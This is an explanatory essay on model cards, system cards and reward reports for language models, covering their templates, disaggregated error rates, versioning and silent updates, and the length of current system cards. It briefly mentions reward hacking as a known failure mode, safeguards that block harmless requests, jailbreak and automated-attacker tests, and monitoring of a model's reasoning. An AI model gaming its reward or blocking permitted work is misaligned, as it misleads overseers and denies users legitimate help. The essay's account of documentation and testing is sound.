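# Model cards and reward reports for deployed language models: what they contain, what they are for and where they fall short

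## What model cards, system cards and reward reports are

Model cards, system cards and reward reports are documents in which the makers of a machine learning system describe what they built, how they tested it and where it fails. A model card is a structured document that describes one trained model's intended uses, test results and limits. Laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards, which are longer and cover a language model along with its safeguards and safety tests. A reward report covers a system already in use. It records what the designers optimise the system for, how they retrain it and what they have changed, and they are supposed to revise the report for as long as the system runs.

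All of these documents are for people who must make decisions about a system but usually cannot look inside it. A hospital may be choosing a model, a programmer may be building on one, and a regulator or an outside researcher may want to know what the developer tested.

### From datasheets to system cards

The idea comes from electronics, where every component has a datasheet with its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the same for the datasets from which models learn. A dataset's creators would read the datasheet's questions before collecting any data, while the answers could still change their plans, and answer them as the work went on. The main readers would be people choosing data for a model. Each new version of the dataset would need an updated datasheet.

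Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, applied the idea to trained models instead of data. They proposed that whoever releases a model publish one or two pages about it. Above all, they wanted disaggregated evaluation, meaning results reported separately for each group or condition and not only as an average. Gebru and colleagues describe three commercial gender classifiers that were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but had error rates as high as 33% on darker-skinned women, a gap that a single accuracy figure would have hidden. Mitchell and colleagues hoped the card's readers would range from engineers and policymakers to the people a model affects, who might use it to seek a remedy. Their two worked examples, a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector, were small models that each did one task.

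Short model cards are now common on Hugging Face, a public website where anyone can share a model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that about 67% of the models there have a card. The median card is about 238 words long.

But a model is usually one part of a larger system. In February 2022 Meta published a prototype system card for the software that ranks posts in the Instagram feed. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) explains why model cards were not enough. One product may use an image classifier to flag harmful posts and another may use a similar classifier to recommend posts, so readers learn little about either product from a card about the classifier. In *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues (2022) propose that a system card give an overview of the components, how they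 interact, and how the system uses data and protected information. Meta wanted both laypeople and experts to understand the card. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), which credits Meta with formalising the concept, argues that a company that puts someone else's model into its own product has to judge the model's risk in that setting, and that a model card alone does not give it enough information to do so.

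Reward reports appeared the same year and focused more on how a system changes over time than on how many components it has. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts itself to earn more. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, argued that many deployed systems work in a similar way, even when nobody describes them so, because their operators watch how people use them and then retrain them. The designers would write the report before deployment and revisit it on a schedule or when an agreed event occurred. Each time, they would add to a changelog, a dated record of changes to the deployed system, so that engineers, users and others with a stake could hold them to what they had written before. The example closest to today's language models was BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta launched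 in August 2022 and designed to improve through its users' feedback. Gilbert and colleagues, who worked at universities and at Hugging Face, compiled that report in place of the chatbot's designers, using Meta's public materials and correspondence with the designers.

Developers of language models took up the system card instead. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains one, with a footnote citing both model cards and system cards as its inspiration. The card counts use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse as parts of the system. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent the months before the March 2023 launch testing it, with help from more than 50 experts. The tests checked, for example, whether the model would help someone plan an attack or identify a private individual. The company that built the model still writes the card, relies heavily on tests run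 before release, and publishes around launch day. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3, 2026, the day it released the model. The readership has grown, however. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, note that regulators, researchers and companies deploying models increasingly treat published evaluations as evidence of how a system behaves.

### How a language model is built, and then changed

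Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge quantity of text, which teaches it to predict the next word. Training adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that store what it learns. Fine-tuning then continues the training on additional, more selective data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge the model's outputs, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Developers also use reinforcement learning to teach recent "reasoning" models to work through a problem at length before they answer.

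Fine-tuning can make two models with the same name behave quite differently. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* compares an early version tuned to follow instructions with the launch version, which OpenAI had also tuned to be helpful and harmless. The launch version was much safer in most cases. A test result for "GPT-4" therefore means little unless the reader knows which version was tested.

Work on the model does not have to stop at release. Abraham and Bucknall sort the later changes by the layer of the deployed system in which they occur:

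- **The model layer** is the weights. A provider can train them further, replace them with a smaller model trained to imitate the larger one, or store them at lower numerical precision to save money.
- **The system layer** surrounds the weights. It includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the provider adds to each conversation), the classifiers that block some requests, the tools and documents the model can reach, and the routing that decides which model answers.
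- **The surface layer** is the product through which the user arrives. The chatbot on a company's website may behave differently from the same company's API, the interface through which other firms' software sends requests to a model.

Serving configuration here means everything around the weights that shapes a model's answers: the system prompt, filters, routing, tools and numerical precision (though Abraham and Bucknall would count precision with the weights). One model can become two products if it is served in different configurations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of a single model. Fable, which is for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

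The configuration can also change while the weights stay the same. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster in February 2026 without changing its weights. In March it fixed a small bug in the component that processes images for GPT-5.4, and told customers that some image tasks might improve. A customer who tested GPT-5.4 on images in early March therefore tested a slightly different system from the one offered under the same name in April.

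### Snapshots and aliases

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, with its own identifier. An alias is a model name that the provider can point at different snapshots. For example, on January 13, 2026, OpenAI switched `gpt-realtime-mini`, the alias for its small voice model, from a snapshot dated October 6, 2025 to one dated December 15, 2025. Software that requested `gpt-realtime-mini` then reached a different model without any change to its code. Customers could still use the old snapshot by requesting `gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06`.

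A model's name does not reliably show whether it is a fixed snapshot or an alias. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* warns that `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a fixed snapshot, although it carries no date and looks like an alias, while the similar `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias. Anthropic promises constant weights for each identifier, but adds that changes to the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic (the step that picks each next word from the model's probabilities) occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour.

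OpenAI announced the January switch with a date and the names of both snapshots. A silent update is a change that affects users but that the provider does not publicly tie to a named version and date. Drift is a change over time in what a model returns for the same request, and an outsider might observe it after either kind of update. One odd reply is weak evidence of drift, since most models' outputs are partly random, and drift alone does not show which layer changed. An update policy states when, why and how the provider will change a deployed system, retest it and announce the result. A changelog can only cover changes already made, so neither can replace the other.

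### Offline and online, static and changing

Gilbert and colleagues ask the writer of a reward report to state whether each test is offline or online, and whether it is static. Offline evaluation does not involve real users, and developers usually do it before release. Online evaluation measures a system while real users are using it. A static evaluation uses a fixed set of data, whereas other tests change over time. All four combinations exist, although people often treat "offline" and "static" as synonyms, probably because offline tests very often use fixed data.

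The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* describes a static and a changing offline test, neither of which involves customers. For the static test, the most familiar kind, OpenAI assembled a fixed set of jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a model into giving help it should refuse, and counted how many the model turned down. In the changing test, an automated attacker reads each of the model's answers and adjusts its next attempt. If the attacker has a budget of *n* attempts, the model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n*.

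Monitoring after launch is online and changing. OpenAI continues to watch the same categories of harm in live use, where the mix of requests shifts as people find new things to ask. The remaining combination, online and static, is less common. An example would be a tutoring service that gives every pupil the same twenty exercises, lets a chatbot help, and counts the correct answers. This would be online because the pupils are real users, and static because the exercises never vary.

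OpenAI's "Production Benchmarks" are offline tests, despite their name. They consist of conversations representative of difficult cases from live use, and OpenAI runs the prompts through the model with the system-level safeguards removed. OpenAI cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic. They also don't measure the failure rate of ChatGPT, which runs with those safeguards.

### One date, and a service that moves

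The central difficulty is that a model card describes a model on one date, while the service can change afterwards. A developer tests a particular set of weights in a particular configuration and publishes the results. The next week it may retrain the model, point an alias at a different model or rewrite the system prompt. The card may then no longer describe what users get, even though it is still accurate about what the developer tested, and later readers cannot tell from the card alone whether this has happened.

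The people who designed these documents knew that a system can change after it is documented. Meta acknowledged in its 2022 announcement that system cards "aren't definitive because AI systems constantly learn and evolve", and suggested time stamps as a partial remedy. Mitchell and colleagues included a field for the model's version in the model card, which helps as long as every change produces a new version and a new card. Gilbert and colleagues doubted that a series of model cards would be enough, partly because a model can change while the interface people use to reach it stays the same.

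Developers revise their cards after publishing them. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, and two days later rewrote the description of one safeguard because the safeguard had changed. Developers also document some later models in supplements to earlier cards. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) covers GPT-5.2 and refers readers to the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 cards for most of its approach to safety, so a careful reader needs all three.

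A card's change log may mostly record changes to the card rather than to the model. The log for GPT-6 Astra had six entries by the end of September 2026. They clarify wording, correct scores from a misconfigured health test, note revised evaluations and add appendices on related models and a new product. None records a change to Astra itself, but that does not establish that the model stayed the same. According to the card, its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the scores published at launch. One model name can therefore cover several versions. For example, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API on May 28, 2026 and kept the name.

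## What a model card should contain

Mitchell and colleagues divided the model card into nine parts, each with a few prompts for the developer to answer. They did not think the list was complete, and they expected developers to adapt it to the model and the card's readers. Each part helps somebody make a decision, usually whether to use the model and, if so, for which task and on whom. Their card for a smile detector shows example answers.

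### The nine parts

The card opens with model details: who built the model and when, its version, type, training method and licence, and where to send questions. A programmer can use these to check that a version is current, or to match a known bug to the version that has it. The developer's name may also point to a conflict of interest. The smile detector's three-line entry describes version 1 of a convolutional neural network, a common design for processing images, which researchers at Google and the University of Toronto trained to recognise faces and then fine-tuned to recognise smiles.

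The section on intended use helps prospective users decide whether the model suits their task. Developers list the main intended uses and users. They also list uses that are out of scope, an idea that Mitchell and colleagues took from warning labels on food and toys. The smile detector is intended for fun applications such as drawing cartoon smiles on photographs, for describing pictures to blind people, and for finding photographs of people smiling. Its developers had younger audiences in mind. They call it unsuitable for detecting emotion because the people who labelled the photographs judged only how a face looked, so an employer would know not to use it to measure staff morale.

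Factors are conditions that may change how well the model works. They include groups of people, instruments (a different camera lens, for example) and environments (a dark room). Under the template, developers list the factors they consider relevant and the factors they tested, and explain any difference. For the smile detector, the relevant factors include age, gender, race, skin type, camera and lighting. The developers tested only age and gender, because no public dataset of smiles had labels for the others. A company with many dark-skinned customers can therefore see that it would have to test the detector on different skin types itself.

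In the metrics part, developers state how they measured performance and why they chose those measures. The choice matters because people disagree about which errors are worse. In Mitchell and colleagues' example, the operators of a surveillance system care most about not missing anyone, while the people under surveillance care most about not being wrongly picked out. Many classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1 and flag a case when the score passes a threshold, so raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Under the template, developers give the threshold and their reason for choosing it. Mitchell and colleagues wanted digital cards to include a slider so that readers could try other values.

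Readers need the evaluation data section to judge whether the tests resemble their own situation. Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing a model for a demographically similar workforce on two datasets, one that matches the staff and another with people on whom the model may perform worse, such as children and the elderly. They also want developers to use public test data so that others can repeat the work. The training data section should ideally be just as detailed, since gaps in the data often become biases in the model. But companies may consider their training data confidential, in which case Mitchell and colleagues ask for at least the distribution of groups within it. The smile detector's developers trained it on one portion of CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, and tested it on another. They called this a basic proof of concept, and it doesn't show how well the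 detector would work on snapshots of ordinary people.

Quantitative analyses are the results, which developers should report for each factor and for combinations of factors. Under ethical considerations, developers state whether the model uses sensitive data, whether it could affect health or safety, who might suffer harm and how likely that is, and what they did about it. If they could not determine a risk, they should record that they considered it. An organisation may realise from this section that it needs an outside review before going further. The smile detector's entry is rather thin, with only a note that the faces belong to public figures and that the model infers nothing new about them.

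The card ends with caveats and recommendations, which show the next user what remains to be tested. The smile detector's caveats are that nobody measured performance by race or skin type, and that CelebA classifies everyone as male or female.

### Disaggregated evaluation

Disaggregated results are the centre of the template, and a little arithmetic explains why. Suppose that a model flags harmful comments on a website. Each comment ends up in one of four boxes. A true positive is a harmful comment that the model flags, and a false negative is a harmful comment that it misses. A false positive is a harmless comment that it flags anyway, and a true negative is a harmless comment that it leaves alone. The two most common error rates are:

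- false positive rate = false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives)
- false negative rate = false negatives ÷ (false negatives + true positives)

The false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that the model flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful comments that it misses.

Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 harmless comments and flags 50 of them. Its false positive rate is 5%, which the website might well accept. But if 900 of the comments came from group A and 100 from group B, and the model flagged 27 from group A and 23 from group B, the rate is 3% for group A and 23% for group B. Harmless comments from group B are flagged nearly eight times as often as those from group A, and the overall rate doesn't show this difference. The overall rate is an average weighted by the size of each group (0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 23% = 5%), so the smaller a group is, the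 less its errors affect the total.

Adding 200 harmful comments to the test shows how much depends on the choice of metric:

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless comments | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless but flagged | 27 | 23 | 50 |
| **False positive rate** | 3% | 23% | 5% |
| Harmful comments | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Harmful but missed | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| **False negative rate** | 10% | 10% | 10% |
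| **Share of flagged comments that were harmless** | 14% | 56% | 22% |

The model misses harmful comments equally often in both groups, so a developer could truthfully report that it satisfies "equality of opportunity". But it fails "equality of odds", which also requires equal false positive rates. The last row shows the false discovery rate, which is the share of flagged comments that are not harmful. A flag on a comment from group B is more likely to be wrong than right. For this reason, Mitchell and colleagues recommend listing all the error rates and explaining which ones the developers prioritised.

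Splitting the results also leaves fewer cases in each group, so Mitchell and colleagues ask for confidence intervals where possible. Group B had 23 errors in 100 comments, which gives a 95% interval of about 15% to 31%, still far above group A's error rate. But if the developers found 2 errors in a subgroup of 10, the interval would run from about 3% to 56%, and they would need more data before concluding anything.

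A model can perform well on average for each of two groups but poorly for people who belong to both. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company could not have discriminated because it hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for its factories. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men. The template therefore includes "intersectional" results, which combine factors such as race and gender, as well as results for each factor alone.

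Someone also has to decide which group each person belongs to. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that it is not always clear whether a dataset should label race or gender at all. If it does, they prefer that people label themselves or, failing that, that the card make clear that the labels record how a person looked to someone else. Annotators assigned the smile detector's labels by looking at each photograph and choosing male or female, and young or old.

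### What the two example cards found

With the threshold at 0.5, the smile detector's card reports four overall error rates, all between 0.04 and 0.14. But the false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for other groups, so many of the older men labelled as smiling were not. Men as a whole also had a higher false negative rate. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the detector might be a poor choice for a diverse audience, and that fine-tuning it on more photographs of older men might help. They thought it might still be suitable for picking out "fun moments" from a collection of pictures. This seems right, since mistakes in that use do little harm.

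Their other card covers TOXICITY, a model Jigsaw developed in 2017 for Perspective API, which scores online comments. The score estimates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic, roughly meaning rude enough to make them leave a discussion. Jigsaw intended the model to help human moderators and give feedback to people writing comments, not to moderate without a human or judge individuals.

The testers built a synthetic test set by writing sentence templates, some toxic and some not, and filling them with different identity terms, such as words for sexual orientations and races. In real comments, people direct disproportionate abuse at certain groups, so a model can learn to treat a group's name as a sign of abuse. The test set exposes this mistake because every term appears in both toxic and harmless sentences.

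The card uses "pinned" AUC as its metric. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and calculating AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold. The pinned version measures each group's comments against a common background of comments about other groups.

Mitchell and colleagues reported the results for version 1 and version 5 side by side. Version 1 performed poorly on several terms, especially "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual". Version 5, which Jigsaw had trained with techniques to reduce bias, treated the terms more equally. The test set and the metric were the same, so the change must have come from the model. Someone who saw only the version 1 results would wrongly reject version 5, while the version 5 results alone would not show that earlier users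 had a worse model. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that every new release needs an updated card.

The test probably measured a real problem, since users of version 1 had already complained about it. But according to the card, the templates cover only a small set of very specific comments, and a developer who works to fix a known weakness on a known test may improve the model more on that test than in general.

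OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) makes the same kind of comparison. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025 to respond better to people in distress, and the addendum compares the new version with the one from August 15. OpenAI reported 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. Like the TOXICITY card, the addendum names both versions, but OpenAI published it on October 27, more than three weeks after people had started using the new version.

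### What changes for a general-purpose language model

The template works best when a model is built for one task. A language model has no natural list of intended uses, because people can ask it for anything they can put into words. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for a customer's "hardest projects" and Sol for "everyday work". These phrases help a customer choose between the two products, but the employer with the camera could not tell from them that its use was unsuitable.

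Developers now handle many out-of-scope uses with safeguards instead of warnings. Anyone can use Claude Fable, for example, but according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations that do security or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos, the configuration with looser safeguards. Whether a request is in scope can therefore depend on which customer makes it.

A language model has no single error rate. Measuring a false positive rate requires a fixed question with a right answer, such as whether a face is smiling. A language model may write a contract in one conversation and debug a program in the next, so developers run dozens of tests, each with its own definition of success. False positive and false negative rates still apply to the model's safeguards. A filter that blocks a harmless chemistry question produces a false positive, and one that lets a dangerous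 request through produces a false negative. *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on the Fable 5 release, notes Anthropic's warning that its precautions are imperfect and may get in the way when they should not.

Developers also test for dangerous capabilities, where a higher score means greater risk, and usually report the result as a level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, reports that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It therefore needs stronger safeguards.

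But a level is only as informative as the rule for reaching it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes very long reviews of system cards, makes this complaint about Anthropic's latest one in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The card describes an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on difficult biology problems. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 days for the earlier Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished in the 16 hours available without the model, and in another, 14 of 16 thought so. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were.

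Anthropic decided that these results did not cross its next biology threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what higher number would have crossed it. Under the template's metrics section, developers should state and explain their decision thresholds. A reader can at least dispute a classifier's threshold of 0.5. Participants' guesses about what they could have done without help are also weak evidence, and 16 people per scenario is a small sample.

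Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had made the wrong decision on a different threshold, which concerns AI systems that speed up AI research. He cited an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that AI was already making research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. Outsiders can therefore dispute a rating, though they may need evidence from outside the card.

The template has no section for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Mitchell and colleagues mention "adversarial testing", but as something to do alongside model cards. Red-teaming has since become one of the main sources of evidence in language models' cards, because typical requests reveal little about what a determined attacker could get from the model.

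### A current system card against the template

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) shows how far system cards have moved from the template. It covers two models, Astra and Sol, and is dated November 17, 2026, the day OpenAI released them.

The equivalent of model details is spread over the first few sections, which are a change log, a safety overview, a section on data and training, and a section on how OpenAI uses the two models internally. None of these headings concerns intended use, which a customer has to look up in the launch announcement. The section on internal use is an addition to the template, which is based on the assumption that a model starts to matter when its developer releases it. But a company's own staff may give a powerful model access to important systems well before then.

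For metrics, OpenAI uses the levels in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing severe risks. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), both models rate Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities, but only Astra rates High for AI self-improvement. Buyers therefore can't assume that two models in one card carry the same risks.

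OpenAI's treatment of evaluation data improves on the template in one respect. It separates the tests used to assign a level from "additional informational assessments", so readers can see which results affected the decision. For biology, it also separates the tests for the High level from those for the Critical level. Mitchell and colleagues did not ask developers to identify the results behind their decisions, although they wanted each part of a card to inform somebody's choice.

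Training data gets much less space than it was meant to have under the template. In the contents list of OpenAI's September card for GPT-6 Astra, "Model Data and Training" takes up about one page, while monitorability (how easily an overseer can detect misbehaviour, for instance by reading the model's reasoning) takes up 28. OpenAI described the data for GPT-5.2, as it did for its other models, as publicly available information from the internet and information from partners, users and human trainers. A reader can learn almost nothing from this about which groups or languages the data covers. Anthropic is no more forthcoming. *Behold Mythos!* lists the training data, training methods, architecture and parameter count of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as undisclosed, and Mowshowitz found no meaningful change in the training section for version 5.2. Under the template, developers should report the distribution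 of groups even when the data is confidential.

Factors have changed too. OpenAI divides its results mostly by type of danger, type of attack and set of safeguards, and less by who the user is. The GPT-6 Astra card and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card for an October update to two other models, do each have a separate test of responses to users under 18. But neither card's section on model safety has a heading for race, gender or dialect, the kinds of factor that led Mitchell and colleagues to write the template.

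Instead of an ethical considerations section, the GPT-6.2 card has sections on safeguards and on threat modelling, which means setting out who might cause serious harm and how. These sections address the template's prompts about risks and mitigations in far more depth than the two sentences in the smile detector's card, but they cover a narrower subject. A threat model is good at describing a malicious user and less suited to unintended harm, such as the disappearance of group B's comments in the invented example.

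Outside testing of GPT-6.2 Astra shows why a model card should describe the safeguards. Before release, SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, tested several variants with the same underlying model checkpoint but different safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant in which OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that screen conversations. The model was supposed to refuse dangerous requests by itself, but it rarely refused one set of misuse requests. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with the full production safeguards refused throughout.

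GPT-6.2 Astra's refusal rate on the same test in the same month could be close to zero or 100%. All the results are correct, but no single one describes the model in general. A reader needs to know which safeguards were active and when the testing took place. SecureBio got access on October 26, received updated launch candidates on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before release. The template's single field for "model version" cannot record all this.

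The card has headings for its overview, training, internal deployment, capabilities and safeguards, but none for planned updates. For the October update, OpenAI published a separate card with its own date and sections on training, jailbreaks, health and hallucinations. This follows Mitchell and colleagues' advice to issue a new card for each release, and it helps readers who know the new card exists. According to the software directory TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), Anthropic will not retire that model before November 9, 2027, so customers have at least one date to plan around.

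### Are system cards now too long?

Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to be one or two pages long. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of Anthropic's June 2026 system card, says the card is 319 pages long, and the reviewer, who reads such cards regularly, admits to skipping parts of it. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 model and system cards totalling roughly 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, and Anthropic's were the longest. At 250 words a minute, an average system card takes about two hours to read, so a policymaker comparing five would need more than a working day. Mitchell and colleagues also hoped that people affected by a model would use its card to seek a remedy, but those people are unlikely to start reading one this long.

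Campsie and colleagues found that the cards are not easy to compare, although this was another purpose of the template. That makes the cards' length a bigger problem. Some cards consist mainly of capability benchmarks and others mainly of safety tests, and the number of results ranges from a handful to dozens. Even when two companies use the same benchmark, they may let the model reason for different lengths of time, give it different tools, or run only some of the tasks. Top models also now score so close to the maximum on several familiar benchmarks that small differences mean little. Developers then switch to harder tests, so the new results can't be compared directly with those of older models.

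There is a good case for long system cards. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) observes that a lot of material has to be included in case something goes wrong, even if it looks exactly as a reader would expect. After an accident, an investigator will want the results of routine tests that readers skipped. Detail also lets people catch mistakes. The day after publishing its card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic removed a quotation from Claude Opus 4.6 that it had attributed to Mythos Preview. Two days after publishing the Fable 5 card, Anthropic corrected several figures that had "Mythos" in place of "Fable", and changed the reasoning effort listed for Fable's best result on one benchmark from "max" to "high". A two-page summary would probably have left out the effort setting, so nobody could have noticed the error.

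Few people have to read a whole model card. Anthropic's cards begin with an executive summary, and OpenAI publishes each section of its card as a separate web page. Reviewers and journalists also report on the cards for other readers. EconoTimes, for example, reported the GPT-6.2 risk ratings the day after release.

Campsie and colleagues tried to go further and fit the most useful findings onto something the size of a Pokémon card. They published the results on Free Systems' *Model Cards* website, which covers 28 models from nine developers. The entry for GPT-6 Astra condenses 28,000 words and includes both the model's strength in advanced mathematics and the finding that tests of business processes "still leave substantial work unfinished". This summary is closer to what the original template offered an ordinary reader than anything in the full card. But the entry also prominently displays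 "CAP 99", a single score for capability, and disaggregated evaluation was supposed to replace such overall scores.

A 300-page model card serves specialists and investigators better than it serves other readers. A hospital choosing a model would gain more from two pages that state the intended uses, the groups and languages the developer tested, the main known failures and the exact version, with links to the full evidence. A developer could put those pages at the front of the long card. An executive summary could serve this purpose, but only if it answers the same questions for every model.

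Comparability is the harder problem, because no summary can make results comparable when companies ran their tests in different ways. That would take shared standards for reporting tests. Mitchell and colleagues doubted that anyone could soon standardise model cards enough to prevent misleading results, whether deliberate or not, and wrote that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. They also recommended outside audits. For example, SecureBio, an outside group, found a weakness while working on GPT-6.2 Astra before launch, and OpenAI corrected it within the month.

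## What a reward report adds about retraining and updates

A developer that changes a model could publish another model card, as Mitchell and colleagues recommended. Gilbert and colleagues thought this would not make anyone accountable for how a system develops in use, so they proposed the reward report instead.

### Why a series of model cards is not enough

A system's effects continue to change after release. Suppose a developer retrains a chatbot to give shorter answers and, two months later, to sound warmer. The model card for each version could report good test results, but neither card would describe how the two changes together affected people who used the chatbot throughout. Gilbert and colleagues worry that successive updates can undermine earlier efforts to limit harm or help vulnerable groups. They also point out that a long conversation can influence someone well after it ends,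 which a test of single replies would miss.

Model cards also leave out much of the designers' reasoning. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to explain their choice of test metrics, but a developer can do that without explaining why it trained the model as it did. A card might report how often a chatbot makes factual errors without mentioning that the developer trained it to win users' approval, what results the developer expected, or what evidence would change the developer's mind.

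Finally, a model can change behind a fixed interface. Model cards can largely solve this problem if every change gets its own identifier and card. But more cards would not explain the developer's reasons, since each one describes only what the developer built and how well it performed. That gap seems to be the best argument for a different kind of document.

A chatbot may also have so many parts that a separate card for each explains little. BlenderBot 3, the Meta chatbot that Gilbert and colleagues used as an example, had a classifier to spot hostile users. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert, 2023) notes that this classifier depended on user feedback, a set of safety classifiers and the judgements of crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks online. If the chatbot behaved badly, a card about the classifier alone would probably not show why.

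### Rewards, policies and feedback

Reward reports use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. Researchers call the program that acts and earns rewards an agent, and the rule by which it chooses its actions a policy. More exactly, a policy assigns a probability to each possible action, given everything the agent has observed so far. The agent's goal is to find the policy with the highest cumulative reward:

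cumulative reward = Σ γᵗrₜ, added up from t = 0 to t = H

rₜ is the reward at step t, and H is the horizon, the number of steps ahead the designers consider. The discount factor γ is greater than 0 and at most 1. A lower γ gives later rewards less weight.

For a chatbot, each reply is an action. The model observes as much of the conversation as fits in its context window, and the user's next message moves the conversation on. Suppose that a thumbs-up is worth 1 and no reaction is worth 0. A user asks a vague question, and the chatbot can either guess what they mean or ask. The guess gets an immediate thumbs-up but is wrong, and the next two replies get no reaction, so the total is 1. A clarifying question gets no reaction at first, but the next two replies each get a thumbs-up, for a total of γ + γ², where γ is the discount factor. Asking is therefore better than guessing if γ is 0.9, when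 it is worth 1.71, but worse if γ is 0.5, when it is worth 0.75. Designers can change how the chatbot treats users through their choice of γ, which users never see.

Gilbert and colleagues concede that language models do not fit this framework exactly. They still think it applies to most systems that learn from data, because ordinary training is a special case with a one-step horizon and accuracy as the reward. In RLHF, the reward usually comes from a separate reward model trained to predict which answers people will prefer. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) observed in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that people often called reward models central to a language model's performance, but that very little information existed about how developers trained and tested them.

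Gilbert and colleagues distinguish three kinds of feedback. Control feedback is how the system responds to what it observes. For example, a chatbot replies differently to an angry message than to a polite one, even though its weights are the same.

Behaviour feedback changes the policy itself. The developer uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to retrain the chatbot or rewrite its prompt, so the same angry message gets a different reply next month.

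Exogenous feedback occurs when the world outside the system changes in response to it. For example, people may stop using search engines for some questions, or fill websites with text from a chatbot, which the chatbot then finds when it searches the web. The designers may not have planned for these changes, and their reward does not account for them.

A model card mainly describes how a model responds to inputs on one date (control feedback). Retraining the model on data from its use (behaviour feedback) makes the card out of date. The model's effects on its users and surroundings (exogenous feedback) can make the card's tests less relevant even if the developer never retrains the model.

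### The six parts of the template

The first part of the template, system details, covers who runs the system, when this version of the reward is in use, and whom to contact. The next part, optimisation intent, covers the goal and why the designers chose a learning system over one with fixed rules. Designers separate performance metrics, which they use in the reward or to tune the system, from oversight metrics, which they only monitor. For a chatbot, the share of messages with a thumbs-up could be a performance metric, and the hours people spend talking to it could be an oversight metric. Designers also list known failure modes, including "reward hacking", in which a system earns a high reward in a way nobody intended.

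Designers use the institutional interface section to describe whose work the system takes over, who else has a stake in the system, and how people can contest its decisions. The implementation section covers the technical details, including how the designers calculate the reward and which algorithm they use.

The implementation section also covers data flow, which matters most for retraining. Designers explain how they collect and store data, how often they retrain each component and why they chose that frequency. They also say whether they filter the data and whether it might be a biased sample. For example, thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on a chatbot come only from users who choose to vote.

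In the evaluation part of a reward report, designers describe their offline evaluations and can refer to a model card for the details, so the report would supplement the card. They then discuss evaluation validity, or how far the offline results support conclusions about the system in use. A model card can contain excellent results without helping a reader judge this. Once people are using the system, the designers add any behaviour they did not expect.

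The last part, system maintenance, has three entries. The reporting cadence is how often the designers plan to revisit the report. Update triggers are events that should make them revisit it sooner, such as a safety metric leaving its permitted range or a demand from a group with the right to request an audit. (Abraham and Bucknall have since proposed more specific triggers for telling the public about a change.) The changelog is where the designers record what they changed, when and why, and what they learned. They also note what they expect from scheduled changes, and at the next review they compare those expectations with what happened.

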